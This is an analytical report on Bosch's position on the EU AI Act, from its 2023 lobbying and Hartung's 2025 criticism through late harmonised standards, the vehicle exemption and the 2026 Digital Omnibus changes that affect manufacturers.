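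Bosch has been in the German lobby register since February 2022, according to Lobbyregister's *Robert Bosch GmbH* (2024). Its entry on the AI Act, *Forderung einer vertrauensfördernden EU Regulierung von KI (AI-Act)* (2026), dates from 25 June 2024, after the law's adoption. In it Bosch calls for regulation that builds trust in AI, with requirements that match the specific risk of each system. The description doesn't mention models. Both the German government and the European Parliament could have agreed with Bosch's request, since the whole Act is based on grading duties by risk.

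The one sign of unease inside Bosch is a talk that its head of IT law, Philipp Haas, gave at a data protection conference in Munich on 29 February 2024. The title slide of *KI-Gesetz* (Haas, 2024) raises the question of whether the law puts the EU at a competitive disadvantage. This suggests that Bosch's lawyers were weighing the drawbacks of the Act as a whole, but it does not establish a company position on foundation models.

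Bosch may have argued its position privately or in submissions to the EU. Any comments it sent on the Commission's 2021 proposal would have come two years before Article 28b. Hartung's criticism of "excessive regulation", which Reuters reported in June 2025, does not establish what Bosch wanted in 2023.

The industry associations were much more outspoken:

- The Federation of German Industries (BDI) asked for measured regulation of the uses of AI, with little administrative burden, in *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023), its September paper on the trilogue.
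- Bitkom welcomed the German government's plan to remove foundation models from the Act in October. In another statement Bitkom called strict rules for models problematic because their providers cannot foresee all the uses.
- The BDI and its French counterpart, MEDEF, opposed the two-tier system in a letter to the negotiators, as Table.Media reported on 17 November.

These papers contain the positions of associations, so none of them is evidence of what Bosch itself wanted. Bosch and Aleph Alpha both belong to Bitkom, and an association that represents both developers and users of models has to agree on a position that may not suit every member.

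### How close Bosch was to Berlin

Bosch and the German government had similar views on industrial policy. In the April briefing, BMWK officials worried that German companies would have to hand sensitive data to American providers and would find it hard to switch. They wanted German industry to invest in large models, and planned to tell executives at a round table that this was in their own interest. BMWK's planning note for the meeting, *Roundtable zu großen KI-Modellen* (2023), proposed inviting ten companies from the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. Bosch is not listed, so it was probably not among them. Seven months later it nevertheless invested in the model developer Aleph Alpha, and Rueckert justified the investment with the same aim of technological sovereignty.

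Habeck's appearance at the funding announcement shows that the minister supported Aleph Alpha and was happy to be seen with a company that had just attracted German money, but it does not show that the investors supported his view of Article 28b.

The timing is also evidence against a joint campaign. Andrulis had criticised the draft in May, and the retreat in Meseberg took place in August. By 13 October Bitkom had already welcomed the German government's position on foundation models. Later that month Habeck called for "innovation-friendly" rules for general-purpose AI after a meeting with French and Italian officials and industry representatives. News of Bosch's investment broke on 6 November. Bosch may have known about the lobbying while negotiating its stake, but there is no sign that it took part.

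Bosch also had a reason to disagree with Berlin, because it builds mostly on other companies' models. If a developer has no duty to test a model or disclose how it works, more of the compliance work falls on the company that uses it. Bareis argued at the time in Verfassungsblog that the joint paper "shifts all compliance and liability costs" from the biggest AI companies to thousands of downstream users. "All" is an exaggeration, because the proposed model cards would have given users some information. But a manufacturer that has to document a high-risk system would rather rely on a supplier's legal duty than on a voluntary code.

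How much Bosch would have gained is uncertain. Developers can pass the cost of compliance on to their customers, and strict rules might have driven out the small European suppliers that Bosch wanted as an alternative to the American ones. One of the uses Bosch was considering in 2023 was an internal search engine, which would be unlikely to count as high-risk, so Bosch would have had few duties of its own to lighten. Siemens and Schaeffler, which had a similar interest in using AI in manufacturing, signed the letter against Parliament's draft. This suggests that industrial users did not necessarily see duties on developers as a benefit.

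## Hartung's warning of June 2025 and what followed

Bosch's chief executive, Stefan Hartung, publicly criticised the AI Act at Bosch Tech Day on 24 June 2025, a year and a half after negotiators had agreed on it. Most of his speech was about products and investment, and the few paragraphs on regulation were milder than the headlines that followed.

### What Hartung said

According to the prepared text by Hartung and Rueckert, Hartung called the EU's plan for uniform rules on trustworthy AI "fundamentally correct" and gave two reasons. AI should serve people, and AI products will sell only if customers trust them. Hartung objected to the way the EU was carrying out the plan:

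- Companies need clear guidelines and defined standards, but these would now come much later. This was causing confusion, especially over high-risk systems, "which include automated driving".
- The law requires companies to test, monitor and document AI systems continuously.
- The mixture of bureaucracy and "strict but unclear requirements" made Europe much less attractive to AI companies than other parts of the world.

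Hartung then turned to sovereignty, which Tanja Rueckert had also raised when Bosch invested in Aleph Alpha. He said a society without outstanding AI capabilities of its own would become more and more dependent on others. He cited Stanford University's AI Index as evidence that Europe was falling behind. The index counted 40 significant AI models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe.

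Reuters put the best-known line of the day, about Europe regulating "itself to death", in its headline, but the line is not in Bosch's published speech. *Bosch CEO warns Europe against over-regulating AI*, a report by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, opens in almost the same words as the Reuters story. In it, Hartung says "we will regulate ourselves to death" because Europe is trying to regulate against technological progress. According to RTÉ, he also recommended that lawmakers limit themselves to a framework covering only the most important points. Bosch marked the published speech "Check against delivery", so Hartung may have added both remarks on stage or made them to reporters. There is no particular reason to doubt them, but the call for a minimal framework goes further than anything in Bosch's text.

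Hartung did not threaten to cut spending. Bosch planned to invest more than 2.5 billion euros in AI by the end of 2027, and expected its sales of software, sensors, computers and network components for assisted and automated driving to double to well over 10 billion euros by the mid-2030s. Hartung did not say where the money would go, and Bosch's AI centre also has sites in Pittsburgh, Bengaluru and Haifa, so these plans don't prove that Bosch was content with Europe as a location. But he named no product that the AI Act had delayed and did not estimate what the law would cost. Bosch did not mention the law in its press release for the event.

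### The lawyer's version

Bosch's head of IT law, Philipp Haas, had already set out similar concerns in more detail in his slides for a talk. The footer is dated 29 February 2024, but the slides cite a German cabinet decision of 13 November 2024. Haas must have finished them after that decision, so the talk probably took place in late 2024 or later.

Haas first listed vague terms in the Act. Its definition of an AI system refers to a certain degree of autonomy, and one of its exceptions depends on whether a system poses "no significant risk". A company has to interpret both terms before it knows whether the high-risk duties apply. Haas then went through those duties one by one.

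Unlike Hartung, Haas also considered how the law could help European companies compete. The law is meant to create legal certainty, and the number of regulated systems might be manageable. It also applies to companies outside Europe if people in the EU use the results of their AI, so foreign competitors can't avoid it by staying abroad. Haas qualified most of these points. Many provisions still needed interpretation, the duties for providers of high-risk systems were considerable, and he questioned how anyone would know whether a result came from an AI system.

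Taken together, the slides and the speech suggest that Bosch wanted a clearer and lighter version of the law. Neither calls for its repeal.

### How late the standards were

Hartung was right about the standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. They missed that deadline and then the extension to August, which the Commission granted in June 2025, the month of the speech. The first harmonised standard, which covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026, about 18 months after the original deadline. The others were still in development.

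Under the original timetable, companies would have had to meet the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 without a single harmonised standard. The European Parliament and the Council later acknowledged in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, that late standards and the slow creation of national authorities had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected".

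Defenders of the Act can reply that a late standard justifies postponing a deadline but not weakening a duty. Companies do not have to use harmonised standards, and the duties for AI inside products were more than two years away when Hartung spoke. This is a good answer to the charge that the law is too demanding. It is weaker on timing, because a manufacturer that designs a machine in 2025 may still be selling it in 2027, and its engineers need to know early what evidence an inspector will accept.

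### Whether the Act covers automated driving

Hartung's only example of a high-risk system was a poor choice, because the Act exempts type-approved vehicles from most of its direct duties. Annex I lists the relevant EU product laws in two sections. The duties apply directly to products under Section A, such as medical devices, but Article 2(2) removes nearly all of those duties for products under Section B, which covers vehicles.

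The principle has stayed the same since 2025, though the wording has changed slightly. In the version published by the Council of the EU (2026), the main provisions that still apply to Section B products are the rule that classifies a system as high-risk, a new article on testing under real conditions, and the articles that amend other EU laws. An automated driving system can therefore be classified as high-risk, as Hartung said, even though the AI Act's articles on testing, monitoring and documentation do not directly bind its maker. A recital in the amending law describes such systems as "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the Act.

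The same recital partly supports Hartung. The product laws are expected to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course", but the recital gives no date. Bosch was planning for a market that it expected to grow into the mid-2030s, and it could not know when those requirements would reach vehicle law or what they would look like. That uncertainty is real, but it comes from vehicle rules that do not exist yet, not from the paperwork Hartung described.

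Even specialists find this part of the law confusing. ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport, told its members in *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026) that high-risk obligations for vehicle safety components would take effect on 2 August 2028. It did not mention that Article 2(2) exempts type-approved vehicles from most of these obligations.

Machinery would have been a better example. It belonged to Section A in 2025, so the duties were due to apply directly to AI safety components in machines that needed an outside assessment. Bosch supplies this industry, and at the same event Rueckert presented a self-learning assistant that helps excavators level the ground. It is uncertain whether the assistant would count as high-risk, because that depends on whether it is a safety component.

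### What the model count can show

None of the AI Act's duties applied in 2024, so the three European models of that year cannot be evidence of how those duties affected European AI. The first bans took effect in February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models followed in August 2025.

A law can still discourage investors and developers before it applies. Aleph Alpha's Andrulis complained of such an effect in 2023, and some may have avoided Europe because of the expected rules. But the count does not separate this effect from others, especially funding. RTÉ reported that in January 2025 President Trump announced private investment of up to 500 billion dollars in American AI infrastructure, and that the EU followed with a plan to mobilise up to 200 billion euros. A better test would compare Europe's share of new models before and after the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and allow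 for differences in funding.

China also fits badly with Hartung's argument. According to Haas's slides, it had regulated generative AI since August 2023 and had rules on algorithms and deepfakes, yet it produced five times as many models as Europe in 2024. A country can therefore have binding AI rules and still produce many models, though this does not show that regulation is harmless, since China's rules and market are very different from Europe's.

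The count of notable models also does not measure the kind of AI that the rest of Hartung's argument was about. His complaints concerned high-risk systems, not the large language models that Bosch mostly takes from its partners. He thought Europe's strength was its industrial experience and the data that came with it. Bosch said that no company had registered more AI patents than it had with the European Patent Office since 2013.

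### The case for continuous checks

Hartung and the Act's defenders disagree most clearly about testing, monitoring and documentation. The European Commission argues that existing laws do not deal adequately with AI because people often cannot find out why a system reached a decision. A rejected job applicant, for example, may have no way to tell whether the system was unfair. The amending law mentions other problems, including unpredictable behaviour, weak robustness and attacks by outsiders. Some of these faults show up only after a product is in use, so a single test before sale would miss them.

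The Act also allows manufacturers to combine its checks with the risk and quality management already required by product law, so a company like Bosch does not have to build a second system from scratch. Bosch's 2020 AI code of ethics promised robust and explainable products, and subsequent checks on systems that make decisions on their own, so Bosch already accepts part of the work that the law requires. The disagreement is about how much of that work a company should have to document, and Hartung's speech contains no figures that would help settle it.

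Hartung and the Commission both think that people will use AI only if they trust it, and the Commission sees the Act as a way to create that trust. Hartung would presumably reply that customers gain nothing from requirements that manufacturers cannot interpret.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, five months after Hartung's speech, the European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the part of the Digital Omnibus that deals with AI. There is no evidence that the speech prompted the proposal.

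The Commission wanted the start of the high-risk duties to depend on when standards and other aids were ready. The final law sets fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The duties now start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for AI inside products, delays of 16 and 12 months according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide. The Commission had proposed the same dates as a backstop. The duties could have started earlier if the aids had been ready, but would have applied from those dates even without standards. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but the duties will still apply if the standards are late again, as they would have under the backstop.

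Industrial products were the hardest part of the negotiations. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026, but disagreement over the products in Annex I delayed it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Before the talks resumed, the chief executives of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens published an open letter. They called for radically simpler digital rules and wanted companies to be able to develop industrial AI without overlapping requirements, according to heise's *Wake-up call from industry*.

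The TÜV Association, which represents German testing organisations, argued the opposite. It told the negotiators that common rules for high-risk AI across all products were the core of the Act. It warned that separate rules for each industry would leave gaps and create a new patchwork of rules, and that Europe would lose the chance to set a worldwide standard for trustworthy AI. The association's members earn money from testing products, so they have an interest in strict requirements. But their warning about a patchwork is reasonable, since a company that puts similar AI into several kinds of product may have to follow several sets of rules.

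The negotiators reached a compromise in May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026. Four of its changes matter to a manufacturer like Bosch:

- **Machinery** moved from Section A to Section B. The Commission's proposal had not included an amendment to the machinery regulation, so this came out of the negotiations. The duties have not disappeared. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* points out, the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery regulation, and they are to apply by 2 August 2028.
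- **Safety components** have a narrower definition. AI that serves only convenience, performance or similar purposes no longer counts, unless a failure would endanger health or safety. An oven's ability to recognise a dish would normally fall outside the definition.
- **Overlapping duties** can shrink for products that remain in Section A. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already gives equal protection.
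- **Existing designs** have a clearer grace period. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the duties start, it can go on selling that model until it changes the design significantly.

The last change is valuable to a company that makes the same part for years. It is less valuable for AI products that receive frequent software updates, because the manufacturer has to judge whether each update is a significant change.

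The Omnibus also strengthened Bosch's position as a customer of model developers. The provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its AI model must agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs, and breaching this duty can now lead to fines.

### Berlin's position and Bosch's silence

Hartung had presented Europe's industrial data as an opportunity, and Friedrich Merz's government has spoken about AI in much the same terms. In August 2026 the economy minister, Katherina Reiche, described industrial AI as an opportunity that Germany must not waste, according to MOZ's *Technologie*. In November she called the combination of German industry and AI a "mega" opportunity, according to Euronews' *Wirtschaftsministerin* (2026).

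Merz put more weight on limits. At the government's Digital Summit that month, he said that AI development must serve people and follow human values, according to Kerl (2026), in *Merz*, an article on the website of Merz's party, the CDU. Rhein-Zeitung's *Digitalgipfel* (2026) reports that he also insisted that people must remain at the centre. Hartung gave almost the same reason for calling the EU's approach correct. But Merz's remarks are too general to show whether he wanted a strict or a lenient AI Act, or what Berlin asked for in the Omnibus negotiations.

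Some of the confusion that Hartung blamed on Europe came from Germany, which was slow to apply the law. The Act's governance chapter took effect in August 2025, but the Bundestag did not schedule its vote on the German implementing law, which settles who supervises companies, until 11 June 2026, according to *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026). A month later, Elektronikpraxis' *EU AI Act betrifft weit mehr deutsche Unternehmen als angenommen* (2026) still listed unclear responsibilities among authorities, missing standards and the postponed deadlines as sources of considerable uncertainty.

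It is unclear whether Bosch took a public position on the Omnibus. Hartung did not sign the chief executives' letter, although its demands for industrial AI resemble his own. Siemens had also signed the 2023 letter on foundation models without Bosch, so Bosch may prefer not to join such campaigns. By spring 2026 Bosch was also giving up its stake in Aleph Alpha, so it had less reason to care about the rules for model developers, though the rules for products mattered to it as much as before.

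### Which complaints the changes met

| Hartung's complaint | What had changed by late 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Standards are late | Later deadlines, one published standard | More time, but little guidance so far |
| Continuous testing, monitoring and documentation | Less overlap with product law, but the duties remain | Largely unmet |
| Strict but unclear requirements | Narrower definition of safety components, guidelines due by August 2027 | Partly met |
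| Uncertainty over automated driving | Member states can allow tests under real conditions, but future vehicle rules remain open | Partly met |

RTÉ reported the call for a framework limited to the most important points, but the call failed. When the European Parliament approved the Omnibus, it stressed that the law's main provisions and risk-based approach remained in place.

Vera Lúcia Raposo was more critical in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and she called the changes "more cosmetic than real" because Brussels had only given itself more time. That is fair for testing and documentation, but it understates the change for machinery, where manufacturers will deal with one law instead of two.

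For other products, how much the extra time helps depends on when the standards bodies finish the remaining standards. If they finish by the summer of 2027, manufacturers will have about a year to apply the standards before the August 2028 deadline. If they do not, companies will face the problem Hartung described in 2025, and the EU will have to decide whether to postpone the duties again.
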